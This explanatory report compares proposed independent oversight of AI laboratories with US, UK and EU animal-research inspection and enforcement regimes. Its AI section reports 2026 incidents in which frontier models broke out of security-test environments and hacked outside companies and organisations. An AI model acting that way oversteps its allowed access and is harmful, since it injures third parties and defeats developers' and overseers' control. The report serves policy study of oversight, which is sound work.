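# Independent oversight bodies for AI research facilities: inspection powers, investigation of violations and corporate secrecy

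## What is an independent oversight body for AI research, and why do people want one?

An independent oversight body for AI research is an outside organisation that checks whether companies building advanced AI follow the rules that apply to them, and that can act on what it finds or cause someone else to act. It may be a public agency or a state-licensed private firm. Companies that train AI models are called developers, and those that train the most capable models are called frontier developers. Nuclear plants, drug trials and animal laboratories have had outside overseers for decades, but AI laboratories mostly admit outsiders by invitation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and in which the developer has a large say over when the work happens, what it covers and what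 is made public.

### Evaluation, audit and inspection

People who write about AI oversight use "evaluation", "audit" and "inspection" loosely, sometimes for the same visit. The differences matter because each activity turns up different facts. An evaluation tests an AI model's capabilities or behaviour. An audit checks a developer's practices and claims against a stated standard and ends in a written opinion. In an inspection, an outsider with a right to be there examines premises, records, systems and staff.

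Suppose a developer called Larkspur has trained a model that is good at finding security flaws in software. An evaluator asks the model to break into a hundred simulated computer networks and reports that it broke into seventy. That result measures the model's ability, and it would be the same whether Larkspur was careful or careless.

Larkspur promises in its published safety policy that it runs break-in tests only on machines with no internet connection, and it hires an auditor to check. The auditor reads the policy, requests records for a sample of tests, interviews the head of security and writes an opinion that, on this evidence, Larkspur keeps its promise. The opinion can be honest but wrong if the sample missed a test run on a connected machine.

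Then an inspector arrives at Larkspur's offices with a legal right to enter, asks for the network logs of every test in May, and finds that one machine was online for six hours. Larkspur's staff hadn't lied to the auditor, because none of them knew the machine had been online.

In practice, evaluations, audits and inspections overlap. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for the study of organisations as well as models, and the audits they recommend would resemble inspections because they would draw on staff interviews and non-public records. They also grade audits on four levels, according to how much confidence the result deserves. Only at the top level could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company, and in January 2026 they judged the upper two levels not yet feasible. The remaining difference is that an auditor usually works under a contract, which a developer can decline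 to sign, whereas Larkspur cannot refuse an inspector.

### What a body needs in order to matter

An oversight body needs more than a statute, a budget and a staff to be effective. It also needs the right to inspect and investigate, the power to compel correction, and independence from the developers it oversees.

The right to see is access to the laboratory without needing the developer's permission. For an AI company, Brundage and colleagues would include the inner workings of models, the training process, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. This right is much less useful if it begins only once somebody has a suspicion. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, show why, using a bill in the US Congress called the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would let regulators request a company's code,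 data and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model; whoever copies them has the model). But regulators would already have to know which company to ask, and outsiders can't tell that a system exists if it stays inside a company, so regulators would need oversight access to find out about it in the first place.

Developers' standing objection to this kind of access is that an inspector who can read everything can also leak it. Much of what a laboratory holds is trade secrets, meaning information that is valuable because competitors lack it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Even Brundage and colleagues, who want auditors to have deep access, accept that many safety and security details are legitimately confidential.

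The right to investigate applies when something has gone wrong. At Larkspur, it would let the inspector examine the six hours in May and anything connected to them, including which outside computers the model reached, who found out, and whether the same thing had happened in April. The most important power here is setting the scope, because if Larkspur could hand over the May logs but withhold April's, it would control what the investigation could find.

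An oversight body may have the power to compel correction itself, by ordering a halt to a test, imposing a fine or withdrawing a licence. A private assessor with no power to punish anyone can refer a suspected violation to an authority that can prosecute or issue orders, but this works only if the authority takes up the case.

Independence is partly financial. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, to work on standard terms so that companies cannot shop around for a friendly auditor, and to observe a waiting period when they move between auditing and industry. Independence also depends on access. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, quotes the AI researcher David Krueger, who argues that groups which can examine a developer only with its permission have to weigh how hard they can press before they lose access. A legal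 right of entry removes that worry, which is a reason to want one even where the developer willingly invites inspectors.

### The research facility and the product

Most safety rules deal with products. A faulty toaster cannot burn a customer until somebody sells it, so regulators can do much of their checking at the point of sale. But AI developers train and test a model and have their own staff use it before any release, and they may never release it. Internal use is a developer's use of a model inside its own organisation, whether or not the model ever reaches the public. Much of the literature calls this internal deployment.

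Internal use is in some respects riskier than public release. Kwon and Casper note that staff often work with "helpful-only" versions of a model, which comply with any request, and that internal systems can have permissions no customer would get, such as changing the company's code, launching training runs and directing other AI systems. An employee could cause harm with such a system, deliberately or through badly written instructions. Thieves could also steal a model's weights before its release. Internal models also shape later products. When Kwon and Casper wrote, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already said that AI wrote about 90 per cent of the company's internal code, so decisions that no outsider sees were already affecting future products.

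The clearest example came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal test. One of the models was already public, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model. OpenAI (2026) had said in an earlier notice that it never intended to release that model, so a rule that takes effect at release would never have applied to it.

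Regulators in other fields start earlier. Kwon and Casper point to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps inspectors on site with live access to monitoring data, and to drug companies, which must send their trial protocols to the Food and Drug Administration before testing begins. The drug comparison is imperfect because a drug stays the same molecule throughout its trial, whereas a developer can retrain an internal model or connect it to new systems at any time, so the findings of a check may no longer apply two months later.

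In April 2025, *AI Behind Closed Doors* described the governance of internal deployment as apparently absent. That is no longer quite right. Nine months later, Kwon and Casper found that new laws in California and New York explicitly address internal use. However, both laws require summaries of risk rather than the underlying test data, and neither defines "extensively", a word that helps determine when a duty begins.

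### Why demand rose in 2026

Between July and September 2026, the public learned that models from four frontier developers had broken into outside organisations' systems during security tests. OpenAI disclosed its case first, followed by Anthropic in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Meta's admission came next, covered in Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), and then news of three break-ins by Google's Gemini. The news came mainly from the developers, at times of their choosing. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing until it told them. Google's incidents dated from May, but the company confirmed them in September, after The Wall Street Journal had the story, according to Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026). Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped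 its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Google had seen no need for public disclosure because the break-ins did the companies no harm. In August, Freedman and Hadfield argued in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* (2026) that if the companies had kept quiet, no independent institution would have discovered the incidents, confirmed what happened or required anyone to disclose them. They were supporting the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would license private verifiers. They slightly overstated the point, because Hugging Face had detected the intrusion into its systems itself and announced it five days before OpenAI disclosed its part. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) also describes how the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had reported 19 actions by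 models against real people and organisations. But the Institute was reporting on tests it ran itself, and Hugging Face could see only what happened on its own systems.

The demands that followed differed considerably. In a letter to Meta, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure duties, and singled out the risks of using pre-release models internally. Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI on 9 September to press for mandatory independent auditing, and objected that the company had dictated the terms of the outside review of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI announced the same day that it also wanted mandatory national safety requirements, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

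The heads of three frontier developers had proposed their own outside bodies that summer. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Amodei's plan is modeled on the US aviation regulator, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers an industry-funded standards body like the one that oversees American stockbrokers, and Sam Altman of OpenAI looks to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Critics fear regulatory capture, in which rules meant to make AI safer end up entrenching the largest companies. Another difficulty is that all three plans, in Axios' summary, call for outside scrutiny of frontier models before public release, which would not cover a model like OpenAI's prototype that was never going to be released.

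### Protecting people and protecting AI systems

Some philosophers also want oversight of AI laboratories because AI systems might one day be capable of suffering. In a 2019 essay that Big Think republished, John Basl and Eric Schwitzgebel argued that researchers will very likely build an AI about as sophisticated as a mouse or a dog before they build one that resembles a human. They added that such a system might have no way to report that it was suffering. They proposed that committees of AI designers, consciousness scientists, ethicists and interested community members review cutting-edge AI research, much as animal care committees review experiments. They thought the committees would probably approve all the AI research under way at the time.

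Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024) look to the same precedent in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*. One of their partial models is the Institutional Animal Care and Use Committee (IACUC), the in-house committee that US research facilities must have to review animal experiments. They also argue that a developer has some selfish reason to care about safety, because it faces liability if its AI injures people, but may have no such reason to care about an AI's welfare. If so, the case for outside pressure is stronger for welfare.

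Oversight of animal laboratories was designed to protect the animals. An inspector who enters an AI laboratory on the public's behalf has nearly the opposite concern, since the system under study may injure people outside the building. AI safety proposals based on animal research oversight use the same methods, such as review committees, site visits and written findings, to address a different danger. How well these methods protect animals does not show whether they would protect the public from an AI model.

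The two purposes can also conflict. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) raises the worry that many standard safety tests work by deceiving the model about its situation, which would be ethically fraught if models turned out to have interests. A safety inspector at Larkspur might well ask for more such tests, and a welfare committee might refuse to approve them. The same paper cites growing evidence of welfare-like states in models, including a "pain direction", a pattern of internal activity found in 25 models that responds to harm aimed at the model. These findings concern how a model functions and leave open whether it feels anything. Long, Sebo and colleagues hope that developers will find policies that serve both purposes, and advise them to consider safety and welfare each on its own terms, with the two teams in regular contact.

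## How are animal research laboratories inspected and disciplined?

In the United States, a scientist who wants to experiment on an animal usually needs permission from a committee that the laboratory's chief executive appoints, and government inspectors check on the work afterwards. In Britain and the European Union, a public authority must approve the experiment before it starts.

In an invented example, surgeons at Marlow State University want to implant a nerve stimulator in 20 rabbits. They plan to withhold painkillers for three days after each operation because they expect the drugs to distort the readings. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research, is paying for the study.

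### Which animals and laboratories the American law covers

The Animal Welfare Act of 1966 is the main federal law on the treatment of research animals. Congress originally wrote it to stop people from stealing pets and selling them to laboratories, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight and Enforcement of the Animal Welfare Act* (2025). The Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), a branch of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), enforces it.

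The Act does not cover most American animal experiments. The definition in the U.S. Code includes dogs, cats, monkeys, guinea pigs, hamsters, rabbits and other warm-blooded animals that the Secretary of Agriculture designates. It excludes birds, rats and mice bred for research, and rats and mice make up the great majority of laboratory mammals. Fish, reptiles and amphibians are also excluded because they are cold-blooded. If the Marlow State surgeons switched to laboratory rats, USDA inspectors would have no authority over the study.

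A "research facility" under the Act is an institution that uses live animals in experiments and buys or transports them in commerce, or receives federal research money. It must register with the USDA, but registering is much easier than getting a licence. *Research Facilities*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires an official with authority to bind the institution to sign a form agreeing to follow the rules. The facility does not have to pass an inspection first, and since 2021 it has not had to renew its registration. The regulations provide for cancelling a registration when a facility gives up animal work, but not as a punishment.

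### The committee inside the laboratory

Each facility's chief executive appoints its animal care committee, the IACUC, which needs only three members. One must be a veterinarian with responsibility for the facility's animals. Another represents the community's interest in how the animals are treated, and must have no other tie to the facility and no close relative with one. On a larger committee, no more than three members may come from the same administrative unit. The committee is, in the regulations' words, "an agent of the research facility", so the laboratory polices itself under government rules.

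The Marlow State surgeons send their committee a written proposal. It gives the species and number of animals, the reason for using animals at all, what the surgeons will do to them, how they will limit pain, and how they will kill the rabbits if the study calls for it. The surgeons must show that they looked for alternatives to painful procedures and name the sources they searched. They must also state in writing that the study does not needlessly repeat earlier work, and consult a veterinarian while planning it. They must normally provide pain relief for painful procedures. They can withhold it only with a written scientific justification, and only for as long as the science requires. If a rabbit is in severe pain that nothing can relieve, they must kill it painlessly at the end of the procedure or sooner.

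A single qualified member, picked by the chair, can approve the proposal unless another member asks for a full review. In a full review, approval requires a majority vote at a meeting with a quorum, and members with a conflict of interest cannot vote. If the committee refuses, it must give its reasons and let the surgeons respond. Nobody else at Marlow State can overrule a refusal, but the university can block a study the committee has approved.

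The committee reviews the care and use of the animals, but the regulations generally bar it from prescribing research methods or setting standards for the design of experiments. None of the approval criteria requires it to decide whether the likely benefit of the nerve stimulator justifies the rabbits' pain.

Once the study is running, the surgeons need the committee's approval for any significant change, and the committee must review the whole study at least every three years. Twice a year, the committee also reviews the university's animal programme and inspects all the places where animals live or undergo procedures. Two members can carry out the inspection, but the university cannot exclude any other member who wants to take part. A majority of the committee must sign the report, which includes any minority views. The report must distinguish significant deficiencies, which threaten or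 may threaten the animals' health or safety, from minor ones, and give a dated plan for correcting each.

The committee must tell APHIS about a significant deficiency only if the facility misses the plan's deadline and the problem persists. It then has 15 business days to report. If the laboratory fixes the fault on time, the record stays in the laboratory's own files, where a visiting inspector can read it. This probably encourages committees to write down what they find, but it also means that the government learns about many faults late, and only if an inspector reads the right report.

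Committees must look into complaints from the public and staff, and the regulations forbid retaliation against employees who report violations. Suppose a technician at Marlow State reports that the surgeons have been withholding painkillers for six days, twice as long as the committee approved. The committee can call a meeting and suspend the study by majority vote, which is faster than any outside authority in the American system can stop it. The Institutional Official, a senior university officer, must then correct the problem and report to APHIS and the NIH.

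### Unannounced visits

USDA's *Animal Welfare Inspection Guide* (2025) requires inspectors to visit every research facility at least once each fiscal year, and the visits are unannounced. The Congressional Research Service counts more than 1,200 of them in fiscal 2024. The same inspectors also cover zoos, breeders and animal dealers. By March 2025, USDA had 115 inspectors and supervisors for about 17,500 licence holders and registered bodies in all. USDA has told a court that it carries out "focused" inspections, which are narrower than full ones, at laboratories accredited by AAALAC, a private body. Two animal protection groups are challenging that practice.

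A facility must admit inspectors during business hours and let them examine and copy the records that the rules require, inspect the animals and buildings, and photograph violations. It must also give APHIS any information about its business that the agency requests for enforcement. During a visit, the inspector tours the facility with one of its representatives, checks the animals, cages, veterinary care and paperwork, and compares her own count of the animals with the facility's. At the exit interview, staff can offer evidence that might change her findings.

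Inspectors have a right of entry, but they may not go through a locked gate without the facility's approval. If nobody with authority is available to accompany them, they leave and cite the facility for failing to provide access. A facility that refuses entry outright receives one of the most serious citations, but the inspector still leaves without seeing the animals.

Inspectors also cannot halt an experiment. The U.S. Code expressly bars the Secretary of Agriculture from interrupting research during an inspection. If an inspector found the Marlow State rabbits in pain on the fifth day, she could photograph them, cite the university and set a next-day deadline for correction, but she could not stop the study herself.

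The class of citation determines how quickly the university must act. The basic citation is a "noncompliant item", such as a rusty cage or a missing record. It becomes a "repeat" if inspectors cited the facility under the same subsection at the previous inspection, or at least three times in three years. A "critical" violation either seriously harmed an animal or was grave in itself, such as falsifying records to mislead the agency. Running a painful study without an approved protocol is also critical if the IACUC failed to respond properly. If serious harm is continuing during the inspection, the citation is "direct". The facility then has at most 14 days to correct the violation, and an inspector must return within 14 days even if staff fix the problem during the visit.

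Marlow State would probably receive a direct citation for the rabbits on their fifth day. The inspector would describe the violation and what the correction should achieve, but let the university choose the method. The university could appeal.

APHIS also makes courtesy visits, during which a facility can ask for advice. APHIS (2025) explained in a June update that an inspector who finds a direct violation during a courtesy visit must end the visit and begin a focused inspection, citing any other violations as well. APHIS later makes an unannounced inspection to check the corrections.

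In March 2026, USDA inspectors cited the California National Primate Research Center at UC Davis, which houses more than 4,000 primates, over several injuries and cramped cages. *USDA Cites UC Davis for Primate Injuries and Inadequate Housing* (Davis Vanguard, 2026) reports that a caretaker accidentally opened the door between two enclosures, and a macaque came through and attacked its neighbour. Another macaque escaped through a damaged door and injured a female so badly that she lost two digits. Two adults were sharing 8.6 square feet when the standard required 10.3. The injuries came from everyday handling and housing rather than experiments, so an inspector could judge them without evaluating the science. The centre had already received more than 15 citations since 2016.

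### From citation to penalty

A citation does not carry a fine. APHIS normally sets a deadline for correction and sends investigators if the facility fails to comply, according to the agency's *Animal Welfare Act Enforcement*. If they find a violation, the mildest response is an official warning, a letter stating that further violations may bring penalties. APHIS's *Enforcement Summaries* states that a warning is neither a penalty nor an enforcement action.

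APHIS can instead offer a settlement. If the facility pays a specified sum, generally within 30 days, and gives up its right to a hearing, the agency closes the case. The University of Wisconsin–Madison received such an offer in September 2023. APHIS's *Revised Settlement Agreement* (2023) for the university begins, "We believe that you violated the Animal Welfare Act".

For serious or chronic violations, USDA lawyers can file a formal complaint. An administrative law judge, who works within the department, hears the case and can fine the facility, order it to stop the violation, or do both. The facility can appeal inside the department and then to a federal appeals court. The U.S. Code sets the maximum fine at $10,000 per violation, and *Adjusted civil monetary penalties* in the Code of Federal Regulations lists the inflation-adjusted maximum as $14,575. Each day counts separately, so three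 extra days without painkillers could cost Marlow State $43,725 if the department treated them as one continuing violation. The department must also consider the gravity of the violation and the institution's size, good faith and record. Knowingly defying an order to stop costs another $2,185 a day.

The harsher sanctions in the Act do not apply to laboratories, because the clauses that create them do not mention research facilities. The department can suspend or revoke the licence of an animal dealer, exhibitor or auction operator, and a court can imprison any of them for up to a year for knowingly violating the Act.

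APHIS's power to seize animals is similarly limited, because it cannot confiscate an animal that the facility is using in research. It can confiscate other animals if they are suffering because of a violation, their health is in danger and the facility refuses to help them. Marlow State's rabbits are in the middle of a study, so the agency could not take them.

Even the power to fine has been in some doubt since the Supreme Court decided *SEC v. Jarkesy* in 2024. As the Congressional Research Service's *Two Years After SEC v. Jarkesy* (2026) explains, the Court held that the US securities regulator cannot impose civil penalties for fraud through its in-house judges, because the accused has a right to a jury. The USDA also uses in-house judges, but the Supreme Court had not decided whether the ruling covers animal welfare cases when Courthouse News' *Study says Supreme Court ruling led to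 less Animal Welfare Act enforcement* (2025) appeared. A federal court in North Carolina had held that the ruling does not apply to fines under the Horse Protection Act. Delcianna Winders, an animal law scholar quoted in the article, expects the same answer for the Animal Welfare Act, because the jury right covers only the kinds of case that existed at the country's founding, and animal welfare cases did not.

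Formal enforcement currently yields very little in penalties. In fiscal 2025, APHIS issued 275 warnings under the Act and obtained eight administrative orders, which imposed a total of $5,500 in civil penalties. These figures cover everyone the Act regulates, including breeders and zoos.

The Justice Department can take cases to the federal courts, which avoids the question about in-house judges. Mondaq's *Federal Agencies Ordered To Prioritize Animal Welfare Enforcement* describes an order by Attorney General Pam Bondi to prioritize such cases, with training for prosecutors and a dedicated team. The campaign appeared at first to target the breeding, import and sale of dogs, and created no new legal duties for laboratories.

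### The funding regime

Losing research money is a much more serious threat to a university than a fine. The Animal Welfare Act requires a federal agency to suspend or revoke its support for a project if the treatment of the animals still violates the standards after the university has been notified and given a chance to correct it. The NIH could therefore stop paying for the rabbit study, and the university could appeal.

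The NIH runs a separate system through its Office of Laboratory Animal Welfare, under the Health Research Extension Act of 1985 and a policy of the Public Health Service, the group of federal health agencies that includes the NIH. To receive funding, an institution must first give the office a written assurance that describes how it cares for animals and promises to follow the policy. The policy covers live vertebrates in any work that the Public Health Service supports or conducts, according to the American Anti-Vivisection Society's outline of the rules. It therefore protects the rats, mice, birds and fish that the Animal Welfare Act leaves out. It also requires a larger committee of at least five members, including a practising scientist, a non-scientist, a veterinarian and someone with no other tie to the institution.

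The office depends heavily on institutions to report themselves. The committee must promptly tell the office, through the Institutional Official, about serious or continuing violations of the policy, serious departures from the standard guide to laboratory animal care, and any suspension of a study. The office can restrict an institution's assurance or withdraw its approval of the assurance. Withdrawal is a powerful threat but an awkward one to carry out, because it would cut off Public Health Service money for all animal research at Marlow State, including work by researchers who had no part in the rabbit surgeries.

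The NIH system works through grants, so it has no power over a laboratory that does not want one. A private company that experiments only on mice bred for research and takes no federal money is outside both the NIH system and the Animal Welfare Act.

### Britain and the European Union

The UK's Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 makes it a crime to perform a "regulated procedure" without a licence. A procedure is regulated if it may cause an animal pain, suffering, distress or lasting harm at least equal to that caused by properly inserting a needle. The Act protects all living vertebrates other than humans, including rats and rabbits, as well as cephalopods such as octopuses.

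If the Marlow State surgeons moved to a British university, they would need three kinds of licence from the Home Office, the interior ministry, before operating. An establishment licence covers the premises and makes named people responsible for the animals' care. A project licence covers the programme of work for up to five years. Each surgeon would also need a personal licence, which depends on training and competence. An in-house committee, called an Animal Welfare and Ethical Review Body, would advise the university on the proposal, but the Home Office would decide whether to approve it.

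Before granting a project licence, the Home Office must also weigh the expected harm to the animals against the expected benefit of the work, which an American committee does not have to do. It could accept that the surgeons had designed their study well and had no alternative to using animals, and still refuse the licence because three days of untreated pain outweighed the benefit of a slightly better nerve stimulator.

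Home Office inspectors, who have medical or veterinary qualifications, advise on these applications and then visit to check that scientists are keeping to their licences. They can do considerably more than American inspectors when they find suffering. An inspector who judges that a rabbit is suffering excessively can require staff to kill it at once. If the animals' welfare urgently requires it, the Home Secretary can immediately suspend a licence for up to three months, which stops the study.

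In less urgent cases, the Home Office can send a reprimand or a compliance notice, change the terms of a licence, or revoke it after giving the holder a chance to object. Without an establishment licence, the university could not do any regulated animal work. Anyone who performs a procedure that no licence authorises can be imprisoned for up to two years.

EU Directive 2010/63 sets similar rules for the member states, and the UK amended its Act in 2012 to comply. A public authority must evaluate and approve each project in advance, and can withdraw its approval if the scientists depart from the plan. Member states decide the penalties, which must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive".

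The directive also requires national authorities to carry out yearly inspections of at least a third of the establishments that use animals, chosen by risk, and of every breeder, supplier and user of primates. "An appropriate proportion" of the visits must be unannounced, but the directive gives no figure. If the European Commission has reason for concern about a country's inspections, it can examine how that country runs them, and the share of unannounced visits is one factor it must consider.

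American rules set the stricter timetable, requiring an unannounced visit every year, while a European laboratory may be inspected only once in three years. But the American government does not approve studies beforehand, and its inspectors cannot interrupt them. European inspectors check a study against a plan that a public authority has already examined.

### How these laws treat secrets

In the same 1985 law that made the committees compulsory, Congress barred their members from releasing a facility's confidential information, including its trade secrets, processes, operations, apparatus and finances, or using it for personal advantage (Section 2157 of the U.S. Code). The penalty is removal from the committee, a fine of up to $1,000 and up to a year in prison. For a wilful violation, the maximum rises to $10,000 and three years. The facility can also sue for its losses and its lawyers'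 fees.

These penalties are much harsher than those for mistreating animals. A committee member who deliberately leaked the design of the nerve stimulator could go to prison for three years, while nobody at Marlow State risks prison under the Act for what happened to the rabbits. The section contains no exception for disclosures in the public interest. The committee must still report uncorrected deficiencies to APHIS, but a member who thought APHIS had ignored a report would take a serious risk by giving confidential details to a newspaper.

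The Act also bars any rule that would require a facility to disclose trade secrets, or privileged or confidential business information, to the public or to the committee during its inspections. Marlow State could therefore keep the stimulator's circuitry secret from the committee. The clause does not mention USDA inspectors, and the regulations require a facility to give them any business information they request for enforcement.

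Inspectors must keep that information confidential, and they may remove records from the premises only if they need them for a suspected violation or other enforcement. Before an inspector takes copies of research records, protocols or committee minutes, the facility may redact proprietary information, and the inspector should allow 24 to 48 hours for this. Inspectors must also leave confidential business information out of their reports. If someone requests the records, the Freedom of Information Act governs what APHIS can release.

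So the inspector can read a document in full on site, but the government's copy may have gaps, and the public may see even less. This system is weak because the facility makes the redactions. If Marlow State blacked out a dosing schedule as proprietary, the inspector would know what it contained, but officials deciding weeks later whether to bring a case would have only the redacted copy unless she or they pressed for the original.

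Similarly, the Health Research Extension Act bars NIH rules from requiring institutions to publicly disclose trade secrets or confidential business information.

Section 24 of the UK Act applies to more people and more kinds of information. It covers anyone who obtains information while carrying out functions under the Act, including inspectors and Home Office officials. They commit an offence if they disclose the information for any purpose other than carrying out those functions and know, or have reasonable grounds to believe, that someone gave it in confidence. The maximum sentence is two years. The information does not have to be commercially valuable, so the section can protect embarrassing details as well as trade secrets. In 2008 the Court of Appeal ruled that the Home Office could rely on section 24 to withhold details of project licences that the British Union for the Abolition of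 Vivisection had sought in a freedom of information request.

Directive 2010/63 offsets some of this secrecy by requiring member states to publish a plain-language summary of each approved project, and the Home Office publishes them too. A summary of the rabbit study would give its purpose, the number of animals, the harm they were likely to suffer and the expected benefits, but not the names of the university or the surgeons.

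## How well has animal research oversight worked?

Nobody knows how much suffering these systems prevent. *Critical Analysis of Assessment Studies of the Animal Ethics Review Process* (Varga, 2013) found only 19 studies of how well animal research committees perform. The few that examined results counted approvals or assessed whether scientists complied, and none measured what happened to the animals. *According to Which Criteria Should We Determine Whether and When IACUCs Are* (John, 2024) still described the literature on the committees' performance as sparse. The evidence is much better on how consistently committees decide and on what happens to laboratories and breeders that break the rules.

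### Whether committees agree

*Reliability of protocol reviews for animal research* (Plous and Herzog, 2001) tested whether two committees would make the same decision about the same research proposal, known as a protocol. A random sample of 50 American committees each submitted three animal behaviour protocols that they had recently reviewed, and a second committee then reviewed each of the 150 protocols. The two sets of decisions were statistically unrelated. When one committee rejected a protocol, the other usually approved it.

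This result is easy to overstate because the committees had approved 98 per cent of their own protocols, according to Hansen, Goodman and Chandna (2012) in *Analysis of Animal Research Ethics Committee Membership at American Institutions*. That leaves about three refusals in 150, too few to reveal a weak relationship between the two sets of decisions. More worryingly, the reviewers judged that 61 per cent of the protocols were hard to understand, poorly designed or unconvincing about the type and number of animals, although nearly all of these studies already had a committee's approval.

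Plous and Herzog compared the reviewers' ratings of separate aspects of each protocol. Varga reports that the reviewers disagreed significantly about everything except how much pain the animals would feel, the one aspect for which they had detailed criteria. This suggests that the committees saw different strengths and weaknesses in the protocols and didn't just follow different procedures. An earlier study by Rebecca Dresser, in which 32 committees reviewed four invented protocols, had a similar result. The committees generally agreed that the scientists should reduce pain and distress, but agreed less about how to assess whether the use of animals was justified.

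So most committees would probably question Marlow State's plan to withhold painkillers for three days, but their views on whether the nerve stimulator was worth the rabbits' pain would vary much more. Clear criteria seem to make reviewers more consistent, although the evidence for this comes from one item in a 25-year-old study of behavioural research.

### Who sits on the committees

Hansen and colleagues used public records requests to obtain the membership lists of oversight committees at the 25 institutions that received the most NIH money in 2010, and had enough information to analyse 21 of them. On average, 67 per cent of members were scientists who experiment on animals, 15 per cent were veterinarians, 10 per cent had no tie to the institution, and 8 per cent were non-scientists with ties to it. Animal researchers made up 93 per cent of the chairs. The average committee had 23 members,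 so about 15 animal researchers could easily outvote the two or three outsiders. The University of Alabama at Birmingham's list did not include the outside member that the rules require.

Hansen and colleagues' affiliations include PETA, which campaigns against animal experiments, but their figures come from lists that the institutions themselves filed with the NIH. The lists do not show whether committees with more animal researchers approve more experiments, and Hansen and colleagues left that question to later work. They did suggest a plausible reason for leniency, that researchers on a committee must submit their own protocols to the same colleagues.

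The argument for including so many researchers is that they know what to look for. John gives the example of a heart study in dogs, where a committee without a specialist in the field might not realise that the scientists could end the experiment before the dogs died. He suggests bringing in specialists from other institutions, who would have the knowledge but wouldn't work alongside the applicant.

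Committees may also lack the expertise to judge whether a scientist needs animals at all. Pippin, Bailey, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Institutional animal care and use committees and the challenges of evaluating animal research proposals*, point out that American law does not require any member to know about methods that could replace animals. Scientists in the United States do not have to use the alternatives they find, although those in the European Union do. American committees also do not have to check a scientist's assurance that a study does not duplicate earlier work. Pippin works for the Physicians Committee for Responsible Medicine, a nonprofit that promotes alternatives to animal research. The paper reviews existing literature and has no new data on how committees behave, although the nonprofit's press release, *Audit Published in Research Integrity and Peer Review Identifies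 Key Failings* (2025), calls it an audit.

*How animal ethics committees make decisions* (Milford, De Clercq and colleagues, 2025) reviews 12 studies from several countries, seven of which relied on committee members' accounts of themselves. In one survey, members said they searched thoroughly for alternatives to animals. But transcripts of 87 discussions at ten American committees, along with Swedish and Canadian paperwork, show that committees considered alternatives only sporadically. The members may well have been sincere, since they were describing their duties rather than what they did in meetings.

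### The case for the committees

Several European countries, including Britain, France and Germany, had approved every application, according to figures cited by Azilagbetor, Shaw and Elger (2024) in *Animal Research Regulation*. Such high rates make the committees look like rubber stamps, but Azilagbetor, Shaw and Elger argue that they may be legitimate, because researchers know the requirements and can design their studies to meet them. If the Marlow State surgeons expected an argument over three days without painkillers, they might ask for one day instead. The committee would have spared the rabbits two days of pain, but its records would show only an approval.

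Committees also change protocols before they approve them. In Sweden, Jann Hau and colleagues examined the minutes of 3,607 committee meetings held between 1989 and 2000. As Varga recounts, the committees approved the great majority of applications but approved 18.1 per cent only after changes. Most of the changes were refinements, which make a procedure less painful or distressing. Several of the altered projects were up for renewal after earlier approval, which suggests that the committees' standards were rising.

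The minutes are better evidence than a survey because they record specific demands. But they don't show whether the scientists made the changes or how much pain this prevented. Sweden's committees are also quite different from American ones. According to Hansen and colleagues, half of their members must be laypeople and animal welfare experts from outside the institution.

Some scientists find American animal research committees too easy to satisfy. In *The institutional review board is an impediment to human research*, Rice (2011) complains that doctors choose animal studies because the committees that review human research are so much slower. His department hired a professional to handle its applications for human studies but needed nobody for the animal ones. He also quotes Larry Carbone, a veterinarian and long-serving committee member, who wrote that animal committees do not "function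 by rejecting animal protocols". Rice's evidence is partly anecdotal, but he is an anaesthesiologist with no ethical objection to using animals, so he has no animal-welfare motive for making the animal committees look weak.

### What inspectors missed

Government inspectors are supposed to catch what the committees overlook. The USDA Office of Inspector General, the department's internal auditor, tested this by accompanying inspectors to 29 research facilities in 11 states and published the results in December 2014. Of the 20 inspectors in the sample, 18 had not completed all the required reviews of protocols and annual reports, and said they did not have time.

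Fourteen inspectors had not sampled protocols for finished experiments. Three had chosen which files to read by walking through the building and seeing which animals were there, so they skipped active protocols whose animals were no longer on site. If the Marlow State surgeons finished in March and one of these inspectors came in June, she would see no rabbits and probably never open the file. One inspector who did compare old protocols with laboratory records told the auditors that she occasionally found violations that way. The auditors considered the sampling rule excessive and accepted that it was partly to blame, since it required inspectors to sample three years of finished protocols at every annual visit.

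The facilities' annual reports were also unreliable. Facilities use these reports to tell the government how many animals experienced pain and whether they received drugs for it. Thirteen of the 29 facilities had put animals in the wrong category or could not produce records to support their figures, and inspectors had cited none of them for it. A facility in Texas had listed most of its monkeys as having received pain relief, regardless of what had happened to them. It admitted the error to the inspector, who neither cited it nor asked for a corrected report.

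Inspectors made at least 500 visits to 107 facilities that had not used any regulated animals for more than two years. Fourteen of these facilities had used none for as long as 13 years. APHIS policy required a full inspection of every active facility every year, so inspectors who lacked time to read protocols still had to visit them. APHIS accepted all 15 of the auditors' recommendations, including one that inspectors record which protocols they had read and why.

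### Discounted fines and abandoned cases

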